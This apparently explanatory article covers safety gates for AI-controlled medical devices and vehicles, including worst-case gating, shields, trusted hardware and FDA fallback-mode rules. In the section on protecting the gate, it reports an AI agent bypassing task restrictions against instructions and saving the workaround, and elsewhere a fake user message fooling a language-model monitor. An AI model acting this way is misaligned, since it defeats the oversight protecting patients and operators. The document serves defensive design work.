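# Fail-safe defaults and trusted hardware for gating AI in medical devices and autonomous machines

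## What a gate does, and what happens when it refuses

A gate is a checker that sits between an AI system and the machinery the system controls. The AI proposes an action, such as a dose of a drug or a change of speed, and the gate allows, blocks or replaces it before anything reaches the actuator (the pump, brake or motor that acts on the world). Engineers use gates where a wrong action could injure someone and where the AI learned its behaviour from data, because such a system comes without a proof that its behaviour is safe. In a full design, the gate refuses an action when its check is inconclusive, the refusal leads to a condition that is itself safe, and the gate runs on hardware that the AI and its surrounding software cannot alter. These three measures developed in separate fields, computer security and the engineering of brakes, reactors and medical devices, and the two fields use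 some of the same words for opposite things.

### From proposal to actuator

The first example is an insulin pump on which a learned model proposes each dose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The pump infuses it under the skin, and a sensor reports the glucose level every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness and, in bad cases, death, while too little lets glucose climb over hours. Learned dosing models have reached small trials. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Pryor and colleagues had six adults spend a week on a system whose dosing algorithm was a compact neural network. The network closely imitated an existing conventional controller, and 99% of its small automatic doses fell within 0.032 units of the original's.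 *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial with similar results, in which patients were in the target glucose range 86.1% of the time with a network and 87.5% with a conventional algorithm. These trials support running a network on a pump. They are weaker evidence for a model that works out its own dosing strategy. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controller of this kind, which learns by trial and error, together with a corrective safety mechanism.

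Suppose the model proposes 4 units of insulin an hour after dinner. The gate receives the proposal, the latest glucose reading and the record of recent doses, and calculates how much earlier insulin is still active. Clinicians call this amount insulin on board, and some automated insulin systems already cap it. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes a version whose cap differs between fasting and the hours after a meal. If 3 units are still active and the cap is 5, the full dose would exceed the cap. The gate can reject the dose or cut it to 2 units, and the pump's motor can run only after the gate has decided.

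The second machine is a car. A learned planner takes in camera, radar and map data and proposes a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Say that it proposes to hold 30 m/s (108 km/h) in fog. A gate can test the proposal with the stopping-distance formula that Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, applies to a warehouse robot:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay between sensing and braking, and a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve. Using illustrative values of 0.25 seconds for the delay, 6 m/s² for the deceleration and 5 metres for the margin, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 7.5 metres before braking starts and 75 metres while braking. It therefore needs 87.5 metres, including the margin. If the sensors reliably show only 80 metres of clear road, the proposal fails. A speed of 28 m/s would need about 77 metres and would pass,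 so the gate could substitute that speed.

The planner's own confidence does not affect the result of this test. The warehouse robot fails at walking pace, however plausible its route, because it needs 0.95 metres and an obstructed view leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. According to Or, the gate can authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback (such as a simple, well-understood controller that takes over from the AI) or escalate to a human.

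A gate can err by allowing an action that does harm or by refusing one that would have been safe, which is a false block. Tightening a rule usually makes the first error less common and the second more common. For example, a lower insulin cap prevents some episodes of low blood sugar but leaves more meals under-dosed.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes both errors in simulation. The researchers trained insulin-advising models with eight methods designed to respect safety limits, but the models frequently broke those limits on simulated patients outside the training set. They then added a shield that forecast how each proposal would affect glucose and made proposals with dangerous forecasts less likely. Time in the target range rose by 13 to 14% for the stronger methods. (The shield makes a risky action less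 likely but doesn't rule it out, so it is weaker than a strict gate.) However, between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a band that includes the clinical limit for low blood sugar, small amounts of noise made the shield repeatedly recommend unnecessary carbohydrates. The researchers switched off the forecasting in that band and relied on the learned model there. Needless interventions can therefore reduce safety as well as convenience, because they give designers a reason to remove a check close to the danger.

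### Permission and the reference monitor

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the classic rule for such checks in a 1975 paper on protecting information in shared computers. Their principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should deny access by default and grant it only under conditions the designer has listed. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which users soon notice, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to allow it wrongly, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

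On the pump, an exclusion rule might be "block any dose above 10 units". That rule would allow a 4-unit dose that the model computed from a sensor that had fallen off the patient. A permission rule would allow a dose only when the reading is recent, the insulin on board is known and the total stays under the cap. It would stop the same dose even if no one had anticipated a detached sensor. The analogy with computers is weak in one respect, because a wrongly refused user complains and tries again, whereas a patient who misses a needed dose may come to harm before anyone looks at the log.

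*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) turns the principle into a rule for AI agents. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every check returns pass, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. In the paper's medical illustration, an out-of-date medication list is enough to block an order. Zabolotnii tested the rule on constructed cases of a coding agent that proposes to write files, so the results come from software, not physical machines. With its example settings, a rival rule that added weighted risk signals into one score let through 56 of the 63 faulty actions that called for a block, although with settings tuned in hindsight it matched the strict rule in every case. In a further set of cases, which another vendor's AI model wrote blind, the strict rule itself let through 35 of 79 faulty actions because it lacked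 detectors for those faults, and treating "unknown" as "no" helps only where a check exists.

Even a complete rule governs only the actions that are checked against it. In the early 1970s, security specialists advising the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, a checker that must meet three requirements: the system always consults it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. The Aerospace Corporation's *AC-25*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls for spacecraft, lists the same three.

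In the car, "always consulted" means that every command to the brakes or steering passes through the gate, including during start-up, diagnostics and software updates. The gate is a separate component so that it can be "small enough to verify". An engineer can examine a stopping-distance check line by line, but not a planner with millions of learned parameters. However, the check is only as reliable as its inputs, and the estimate of how much road is clear may come from a large learned vision system.

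### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" for a system that denies access by default. Brake engineers use the same word for a part that breaks without hurting anyone. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, describes the two meanings as opposing design alternatives and advises authors not to use the term without defining it. In the first meaning, more clearly called "fail-secure", a failing system stays secure but may damage something. In the second, it prevents damage to life and property but may let an intruder in. During a fire, an electronically locked door would stay locked if it were fail-safe in the first sense and open if it were fail-safe in the second.

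Four narrower terms avoid the ambiguity. A fail-safe default is the behaviour designers choose in advance for when permission is missing, a check fails or a part breaks. A gate is fail-closed if it refuses all actions whenever it cannot complete its check, and fail-open if it lets them through in that case. A system is fail-operational if it can keep performing a needed function after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. One design may need both a fail-closed gate and a fail-operational machine. For example, a car must still be able to steer after its gate refuses the planner's path.

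### What a refusal does to four machines

Whether a refusal protects anyone depends on the machine's safe state. A passive safe state is one the machine reaches by doing nothing or by cutting power. In railway air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. An active safe state is one the machine must reach or hold by continuing to act correctly.

Insulin infusion is almost an easy case for a gate. If the gate refuses a dose, the pump does nothing and no new insulin enters the body. But this is safe only for a limited time, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours becomes dangerously ill. Insulin from the last dose also keeps acting after a refusal, so if glucose is already low, the patient needs sugar as well as a stopped pump. The shield that Kwon and colleagues built therefore blocks all insulin and calls for carbohydrates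 when glucose is below 60 mg/dL.

A ventilator has no comparable pause, because switching it off harms a patient who cannot breathe unaided within minutes. If a gate rejects a learned model's new pressure setting, the device must keep delivering breaths, perhaps at the last accepted setting or at a plain backup rate. The safe state is therefore active, and the device has to be fail-operational.

Cutting power to the motor leaves a car travelling at 30 m/s with nothing steering it. On the values used above, a full stop takes a little over five seconds, and the brakes, the steering and some estimate of the lane's position must work throughout. The dangerous interval runs from the gate's refusal until the car is parked off the road, when its safe state becomes passive.

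Doing nothing is more dangerous for a drone with rotors, because it falls. From a height of 50 metres, ignoring air resistance, it reaches the ground in about 3.2 seconds at roughly 31 m/s. Hovering and controlled landing both require active control, and the battery limits how long the drone can hover. The same decision to block a command can therefore cause a tolerable pause in one machine and a crash in another, so choosing a gate's default requires knowing what the machine is doing at that moment.

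### The argument for combining the three measures

The case for joining doubt-averse gates, safe states and protected hardware rests on four premises.

Harm can be irreversible and can arrive faster than a person can review the action. Injected insulin can't be taken back, and a car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres while a reviewer takes two seconds to respond. Review time is less of a problem for the pump, since insulin acts over hours and an alert patient could approve each dose, but a sleeping patient could not. Zabolotnii treats human review as an option only while a qualified person can answer before the deadline, and otherwise requires the system to defer or stop.

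No one can fully verify the model either, so the gate must refuse an action when there is doubt about it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that learned models make statistical errors and cannot be trusted on inputs unlike their training data, which existing methods have trouble recognising. Engineers also cannot find the gaps by inspecting the network's internals. The report compares a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards require for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because one rate is for mistakes per image and the other is for failures of a whole subsystem, but using the same units would probably not close the gap.

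One objection is that there are no proofs for human drivers either, and that a gate that keeps overruling a good model may do more harm than the model would. This is a reasonable objection wherever inaction is dangerous. "Against the action" therefore has to mean in favour of whatever is safer. For example, the National Academies recommend that a car slow down and leave more room when it meets something unfamiliar. How to measure the doubt is a separate problem.

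The third premise, which follows from the four machines, is that refusal helps only if what comes after it is safe. For this reason, Or makes an adequate fallback one of the conditions for authorising an action. On that view, a gate should refuse a manoeuvre that looks harmless now if it would leave the car with no safe way out a few seconds later.

Finally, a gate gives no protection if other software can alter or bypass it. If the gate runs as an ordinary program beside the planner, a fault or an intruder that gains control of the operating system can raise the speed limit in the gate's memory or send commands directly to the brakes. The AI itself may also find a way around the gate. Zabolotnii recounts a reported incident in which an AI agent found an interface that let it bypass the restrictions on its task. The agent used it, although its instructions expressly forbade this, and saved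 the workaround for later tasks.

Two hardware features address alteration of the gate. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code the processor loaded into that area. The fourth premise does not specifically require either feature, since a separate microcontroller wired between the planner's computer and the brakes could also prevent the planner from altering the gate. Neither feature stops commands from reaching the brakes through a second wire that bypasses the gate.

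## Pessimistic gating: blocking until an action is shown to be safe

A gate that refuses when in doubt needs a way to measure the doubt. Suppose that several models of the patient or the road fit the data so far, and that each gives its own probability that the proposed action will cause harm. Call the probability from model i pᵢ. Each model also has a weight wᵢ, which expresses how plausible it is in light of the data, and the weights add up to 1. A designer can then choose among three rules:

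- The average-case rule allows the action if the weighted average of the estimates, Σ wᵢpᵢ, is below a threshold.
- The worst-case rule allows the action if the highest pᵢ among the plausible models is below the threshold.
- The mandatory-check rule allows the action only if every required check returns "pass", so "unknown" counts as a failure.

Pessimistic gating in the strict sense follows the worst-case rule, which judges an action by the highest estimate of harm from any theory under consideration. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues for this rule in cases where several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is correct. Averaging their estimates can lead the gate to approve a harmful action if the other theories outweigh the correct one. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct theory's, so a gate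 that relies on it never understates the risk, provided the correct theory is included. The rule also lets the most alarmist theory block an action on its own, so the designer has to decide which theories are credible enough to include.

### Deriving the threshold

The threshold should depend on what is at stake. Let a safe action gain B, let a harmful one cost L, and let blocking cost c, all in the same units. If the probability of harm is p, allowing the action is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and blocking it is worth −c. Allowing is the better choice when

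(1 − p)B − pL > −c

which rearranges to

p < (B + c)/(B + L)

If B = 1, L = 999 and c = 0, meaning that blocking carries no penalty, the threshold is 1/1000, or 0.001. In this example, three models assess an insulin dose as follows.

| Model | Weight | Estimated probability of harm | Weight × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.000120 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.000175 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.000200 |

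The last column adds up to 0.000495, about half the threshold, so the average-case rule allows the dose. The worst-case rule blocks it because the risk under model 3 is four times the threshold. If model 3 is right, allowing the dose is worth −3 on average, while blocking it is worth 0.

Now suppose blocking is worth −9 whichever model is right. The threshold rises to 10/1000, or 0.01, and the dose passes under both rules. The dose is still worth −3 if model 3 is right, but that is better than the −9 from blocking. A designer would assign −9 to blocking if it carried a 0.9% chance of the same harm, since 0.009 × 999 is about 9.

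The evidence about the dose is the same in both cases, and only the harm from the default differs, so the gate's decision should account for that harm. A designer who sets c to zero assumes that blocking does no harm, which is roughly true of an insulin pump for a short while and false of a ventilator. The harm from blocking is also uncertain. A gate that uses the worst estimate for acting and a typical one for blocking is biased towards blocking before it receives any evidence, so a consistently pessimistic gate would compare the worst case of each.

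### Mandatory checks and weighted scores

Many gates use several warning signals instead of one probability. On the pump, these might be a stale glucose reading, an unknown amount of insulin on board and a total above the cap. A scoring gate gives each signal a weight, adds up the weights of those that fire and refuses if the sum reaches a limit. Zabolotnii examined example settings with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a limit of 0.6. If the stale reading has the largest weight and is the only fault, the score is 0.45 and the pump delivers the dose, because the two passed checks offset the failed one.

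The mandatory-check rule does not allow this, because it joins the checks with a logical "and", so one failure makes the whole condition false. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that can each fire alone, the two designs agree on every case only if the score's limit is no higher than its smallest weight. With a higher limit, the score allows a case in which only the signal with the smallest weight fires. With a limit of 0.25 or less, any single signal is enough to refuse, so the score acts like the mandatory-check rule. The proof does not cover graded or noisy signals.

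One vendor's documentation uses the additive pattern in its introductory example, where a message that is 85% likely to be a request for login credentials scores only 0.38 and passes. A single score is also an easy target for manipulation. Zabolotnii describes a research deployment that held back any action that a language-model monitor rated 3 out of 10 or higher. When the researchers attacked their own system with a fake user message, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below the limit.

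Mandatory checks also block some safe actions, because false alarms accumulate. Ten checks that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time will wrongly block between 1% and 10% of safe actions, depending on how often the alarms coincide, and 9.6% if they are independent. At that rate, a pump that makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, would wrongly refuse more than 25 of them. Mandatory checks also still need thresholds. To check that a reading is recent, for example, someone has to choose how many minutes old it can be, and the reasoning about B, L and c applies to that choice too.

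### What a clean record proves

Model 3 had only 5% of the weight, and it is tempting to dismiss it. The rule of three shows how much evidence that would take. If each trial has a probability p of harm and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest p that a clean record leaves open at the 95% level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

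The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 750 doses without harm, the upper bound is 0.004, which is model 3's estimate. Lowering the bound to the 0.001 threshold takes about 3,000 trials without harm, and the 0.01 threshold takes about 300. One harmful event raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching the same threshold then takes over 50% more trials.

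Showing that a harm is very rare can take an impractical number of trials. Showing a rate of one harm in a billion decisions, similar to figures the National Academies report for critical subsystems, would take 3 billion decisions without harm. That is about 28,500 years on one pump, or almost three years on 10,000 pumps. Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A pump's decisions for one patient in one day share the same sensor, meals and model weaknesses, and a software update arguably restarts the count. A clean record therefore cannot, by itself, satisfy a worst-case gate when the possible harm is severe and rare. Designers also need knowledge of the mechanism, such as how insulin accumulates or how far a car travels while braking, which can rule out a harmful explanation without billions of trials.

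For less extreme risks, evidence does accumulate at a useful rate. A run of 750 harmless doses has an 86% chance under model 1 and a 5% chance under model 3. By Bayes' rule, such a run would cut model 3's weight from 5% to about 0.3%. But a gate that blocks the dose also prevents those 750 trials, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this in theory by giving the agent a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is an idealised learner that chooses its own actions, so the pessimism is part of the agent rather than a separate gate. It ranks its models of the world by weight and selects from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward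 across the selected models. In the dosing example, a β of 0.90 would keep only models 1 and 2, and a β of 0.99 would keep all three.

At each step the agent may hand the decision to the mentor. To decide whether to do so, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. This lets the agent learn from actions it would have been too cautious to try.

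Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. For any such event in a class the designers choose, β can be set so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event, which on the pump could be a dangerous combination of dose, exercise and illness that nobody thought to list.

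The proofs assume that the agent's initial models include the true environment and the mentor's true behaviour, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some fixed positive level. The required calculations are intractable in general. The safety result also doesn't cover the mentor's mistakes, and it requires a mentor who responds. A sleeping patient can't respond, although a conventional dosing algorithm might.

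### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

The bounds that Bengio and colleagues derive apply directly to a gate. The simpler one covers independent observations from a fixed source. The gate finds the model with the highest product of weight and harm estimate, and after enough observations the true probability of harm is no higher than that model's estimate. In the table this is model 3, so the gate would use 0.004 and block the dose at c = 0. The result requires that the models be distinct and that the true one be among them with some initial weight. It doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so there would be no way to tell whether a gate in service had reached that number.

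A controller's actions also change the data it sees, which breaks the assumption of independence. The second bound does not need that assumption. It counts a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the weight the true model had before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the plausible models is never below the true probability of harm.

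Suppose the three dosing models each started with a weight of one third, and the designer wants 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so 0.01 is low enough. Model 3 now holds 5% of the weight, so it stays in the set and the dose is blocked. After 750 more harmless doses, its share would fall to 0.3% and it would drop out. The highest remaining estimate would then be 0.0005, and the dose would be allowed. Setting α to 0.1 would exclude model 3 immediately, but the guarantee would no longer hold. In practice, nobody knows the initial weight of the true model, or whether it had any, so the choice of α is partly a guess.

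A small α also helps when harm is known only through a sensor. Until the sensor first fails, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes the sensor to report harm" fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both in the set, and if the true theory counts interference with the sensor as harmful, the gate can block an action that would cause it.

Bengio and colleagues tested a gate built on each bound in a simulated game. On each of up to 25 turns, the agent chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. A reward above a set level counts as an explosion and ends the game, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. They compared the two gates with an average-case gate and a "cheating" gate that used the true probabilities, across 10,000 games.

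The gate based on the second bound rejected almost everything when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the gate rejected almost nothing and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as the average-case gate, sometimes better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both. The average-case gate had no deaths at strict thresholds. The game therefore shows no clear advantage for pessimism, but the set-up favours averaging. The computer drew the hidden string from the same distribution that the agent assumed, so the agent's weights were right from the start, whereas pessimism is meant for cases where the weights may be wrong. Each of the 1,024 possible strings also began with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00005, which is low enough that the gate blocks nearly everything.

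Even the cheating gate allowed many deaths when its threshold was 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of dying. Likewise, if the pump made 288 decisions a day, each with a risk at the 0.001 threshold, the chance of at least one harm per day would be 25%. Designers therefore have to derive the limit on each action from a limit on the whole sequence.

### Shields for sequences of actions

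A shield is a gate that works from a known model of the machine and its surroundings. The model, called a Markov decision process (MDP), lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every outcome. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that must keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a set limit. This is difficult because the shield must judge the current action without knowing what the agent would do at other points.

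The worked example has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can act safely or take an action with a 10% chance of disaster. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. The total risk is therefore 10% if the agent always acts safely and 27.1% if it never does, and the limit is 20%. At the first stage, the agent proposes to choose between the risky and the safe action with equal probability.

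An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour from then on. The total risk is then 0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 10%, or 14.5%, and the shield allows the proposal. A pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour, which gives 0.5 × 27.1% + 0.5 × 19%, or 23.05%, and it blocks the proposal. Both shields keep a running tally, so under the pessimistic shield, an agent that has acted safely for long enough may take a risk later.

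Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both guarantee the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have kept it anyway. Suppose a machine goes left or right with equal probability, each side offers a safe action and one that ends in certain disaster, and the limit is 50%. An agent that takes the disastrous action on only one side stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides has a 100% risk. The shield can check only the current action, so it can't distinguish these agents. If it allows the disastrous action on both sides, the second kind of agent breaks the limit, and if it forbids the action on one side, it obstructs an agent that would have taken it only there and complied.

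The optimistic shield never obstructs a compliant agent but may allow the limit to be exceeded, whereas the pessimistic shield always enforces the limit but may block any agent whose behaviour so far is consistent with an unsafe plan. When the limit is zero, the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, enforces the limit without obstructing compliant agents.

In simulated tests, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical one, which were often very few. In a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, where the limit was 20%, the classical shield allowed 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent proposed. Heck and colleagues built another shield from logs of the agent's behaviour, adding a logged choice only if the worst-case total stayed within the limit. This shield allowed 97% of the proposed actions with the 20% limit, but only 2% with a limit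 of 5%. Such a shield can keep learning in service, but only between runs, because relaxing it during a run can let unsafe behaviour through.

All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are correct, and nobody has such a model of a patient's metabolism or of city traffic. The Bayesian bounds account for uncertainty about which model is right, while the shields take the model as given and account for uncertainty about the agent's later behaviour. A gate on a car must handle both, and neither result covers the combination.

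### What imperfect judges must give up

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) names two competing aims for a gate, soundness and transparency. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters any action of an agent whose proposals all comply. A gate with perfect checks can be both if every violation shows up at a definite point in the record of actions. The policy "Insulin on board never exceeds 5 units" meets this condition, but "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not. Under the second policy, the gate can't recall a payment that is never confirmed, and blocking the payment would obstruct an agent that was about to confirm it.

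The theory covers software assistants that send e-mails and move money. It assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so blocking can never cause a violation. That assumption is reasonable for an unsent e-mail, but a car keeps moving while a gate blocks its commands.

Perfect checks are rare. A fallible judge must decide, for example, whether a message contains private data or whether a shape in the fog is a pedestrian. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result from statistics, to show that for any given rate of missed violations, there is a lowest rate of false blocks that any combination of judges using the same information can achieve. Unless that information perfectly separates safe from unsafe actions, the gate must give up some soundness, some transparency or some of each. Only better information, such as data from another sensor, can improve this tradeoff.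 The result assumes that the gate's decisions do not change the cases it receives.

A designer can still certify a judge's miss rate by testing the judge on known violations and setting its threshold so that the expected rate stays below a target. This assumes that violations in service resemble those in the test, and a judge that blocks everything always meets the target. Ray tried 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious. With a target of 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything. The small sample seems to explain this. Each calibration used about half of the malicious instructions, and with 18 examples and no misses, the method cannot certify a rate below 1/19, or 5.3%. This is the same small-sample problem as in the rule of three, with even fewer trials. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

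Ray also ran an AI assistant with and without a gate, for 949 episodes each. The stricter of two gates cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes. It also blocked 78% of the assistant's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a matched comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A refusal changes what the agent tries next, so records from ungated operation poorly predict how the same system will behave behind a gate.

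### When blocking is risky too

These results support the objection that pessimism blocks too much. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The objection is stronger still where blocking is dangerous, because the gate then has no safe option. Zabolotnii accepts that a gate that blocks whenever any check fails can cause harm by delaying care or denying service.

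The theoretical paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains a partial reply. It proposes a system that estimates probabilities and is "disinterested", meaning that its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. The estimate is an average over hypotheses with a safety margin, so this is not a worst-case gate.

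Comparing the risk of an action with the risk of withholding it can change the gate's decision. Suppose a new ventilator setting carries a 0.4% risk of serious harm and keeping the old setting carries a 5% risk. A fixed limit of 0.1% would block the change. A rule that compares the two options would allow it, because the change lowers the risk of harm. In the threshold formula, c makes the same correction.

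The paper leaves other problems partly unresolved. Where its estimates may be poor, it recommends wider margins and abstention, which helps only if abstaining is safe, as the main analysis assumes. Bengio and colleagues state that settings where abstention carries risk need a separate analysis of the threshold, and that a system that acts needs a conservative default action for when the proposed one looks too dangerous. They also note that many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the releases but leave the details to future work.

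Pessimism alone cannot determine the default action. If the gate rejects 30 m/s in the fog, it still has to choose another action, and 28 m/s, hard braking and pulling over each have their own worst case. Hard braking may be the worst of the three if a lorry is close behind. A worst-case rule can rank these options only if engineers have built them and estimated their risks beforehand.

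## Safe states in medical devices

Medical engineers call the prepared default a fallback mode. The devices that need one are closed-loop systems, in which a sensor measures something in the patient's body, an algorithm compares the reading with a target, and an actuator adjusts the supply of a drug, a gas or electrical stimulation. Examples include automated insulin pumps, ventilators that set their own oxygen level, and anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity.

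### What regulators ask of a fallback mode

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a fallback mode as the mode or state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop medical controllers.

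A device must detect a fault before it can enter a safe state. A disconnected sensor is easy to notice because its readings stop, but an implausible estimate is harder to catch because numbers keep arriving. For example, a surgical tool that seals tissue with electric current can disturb the brain-wave signal that an anaesthesia system uses to estimate how deeply the patient is asleep, and the system may then change the dose in response to the interference. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how the algorithm responds to poor or missing signals and whether the device should switch to a backup sensor. Software failure is also hard to detect because a frozen program cannot report that it has frozen, so something outside the program has to detect it.

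The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and switches to open-loop delivery, continuing at a preset rate without feedback. The screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses given by hand in the meantime. Otherwise it would underestimate the amount of drug in the body, and a limit based on that estimate would allow too much.

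Many fallback modes end with a person taking over, and the guidance calls for testing that person's response as well as the device. Manufacturers should allow for the user's reaction time and training, and the fallback mode should not interfere with someone taking control. They should simulate sensor dropouts and failed actuators under worst-case conditions, using a virtual patient either alone or connected to the real hardware. If safety depends on the user spotting a danger and stepping in, they should provide test results showing that users do so. The guidance offers little on machine learning beyond recommending that manufacturers describe the model and its training data and discuss the test plan with the agency.

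None of this advice is binding. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law, and the FDA recommends IEC 60601-1-10 "or an equivalent method", so the standard is voluntary too. The quality-system regulation, which governs how companies design and test devices, is binding. So are special controls, the conditions that the FDA attaches to a type of medium-risk device. An FDA order of December 2019 created such a type for software that automatically calculates insulin doses, and the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) created another for pumps that such software can command.

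One special control requires the manufacturer to document measures that keep therapy safe when communication with connected devices is interrupted, lost or re-established, according to the text reproduced by Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device records. The manufacturer must also show by testing that the system correctly handles and logs critical events during the interruption. The rule specifies the required outcome but lets the manufacturer choose the fallback, provided the FDA judges the measures appropriate.

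### How an insulin pump falls back

An automated insulin pump can fall back in several steps, each relying less on the sensor and algorithm and more on the patient.

In normal operation, the algorithm raises and lowers the insulin dose as new glucose readings arrive. If it predicts low blood sugar, it suspends delivery. For example, if glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will pass 70 mg/dL, a common limit for low blood sugar, in 20 minutes. A controller that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead therefore stops the insulin now. The FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin at set thresholds. In February 2026 the agency cleared a predictive version from Medtronic (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

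The controller has to predict because insulin already under the skin keeps working. In a simplified model, active insulin decays exponentially with a time constant of two hours. A patient on a steady background (basal) rate of 1 unit an hour then has about 2 units active at any time. If the pump stops, this is how much remains:

| Time since the pump stopped | Share of the basal insulin still active |
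|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 2 hours | 37% |
| 4 hours | 14% |
| 6 hours | 5% |

A suspension therefore does little for a patient whose glucose is already low, but it can prevent a low that is still 20 or 30 minutes away. The same figures also explain why a long suspension is dangerous. With almost no insulin, the body cannot use glucose properly and burns fat instead, which releases acids into the blood and leads to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Pump users are especially at risk because they normally take no long-acting insulin as a reserve. Low blood sugar can disable someone within minutes, while ketoacidosis takes hours to develop, so stopping insulin is a good first response but becomes dangerous if it continues. The harm from blocking, c in the threshold formula, grows with every hour without insulin, so a gate that uses the same c for the first refused dose and the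 seventieth in a row has the wrong value for at least one of them.

Losing the sensor calls for a different response, because the pump no longer has data showing whether glucose is heading too low or too high. The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. According to the clearance record that Innolitics reproduces, the user then receives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin until a valid reading arrives. The preset rate is a compromise between two worse options. Delivering no insulin would lead to ketoacidosis if it went on long enough. Holding the last automatic rate could also be dangerous, because the algorithm may have set it in response to a meal. If that rate was 2.4 units an hour and the preset rate is 0.8, holding it for three hours would deliver 4.8 units more than the preset programme, with no sensor reading to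 show the effect.

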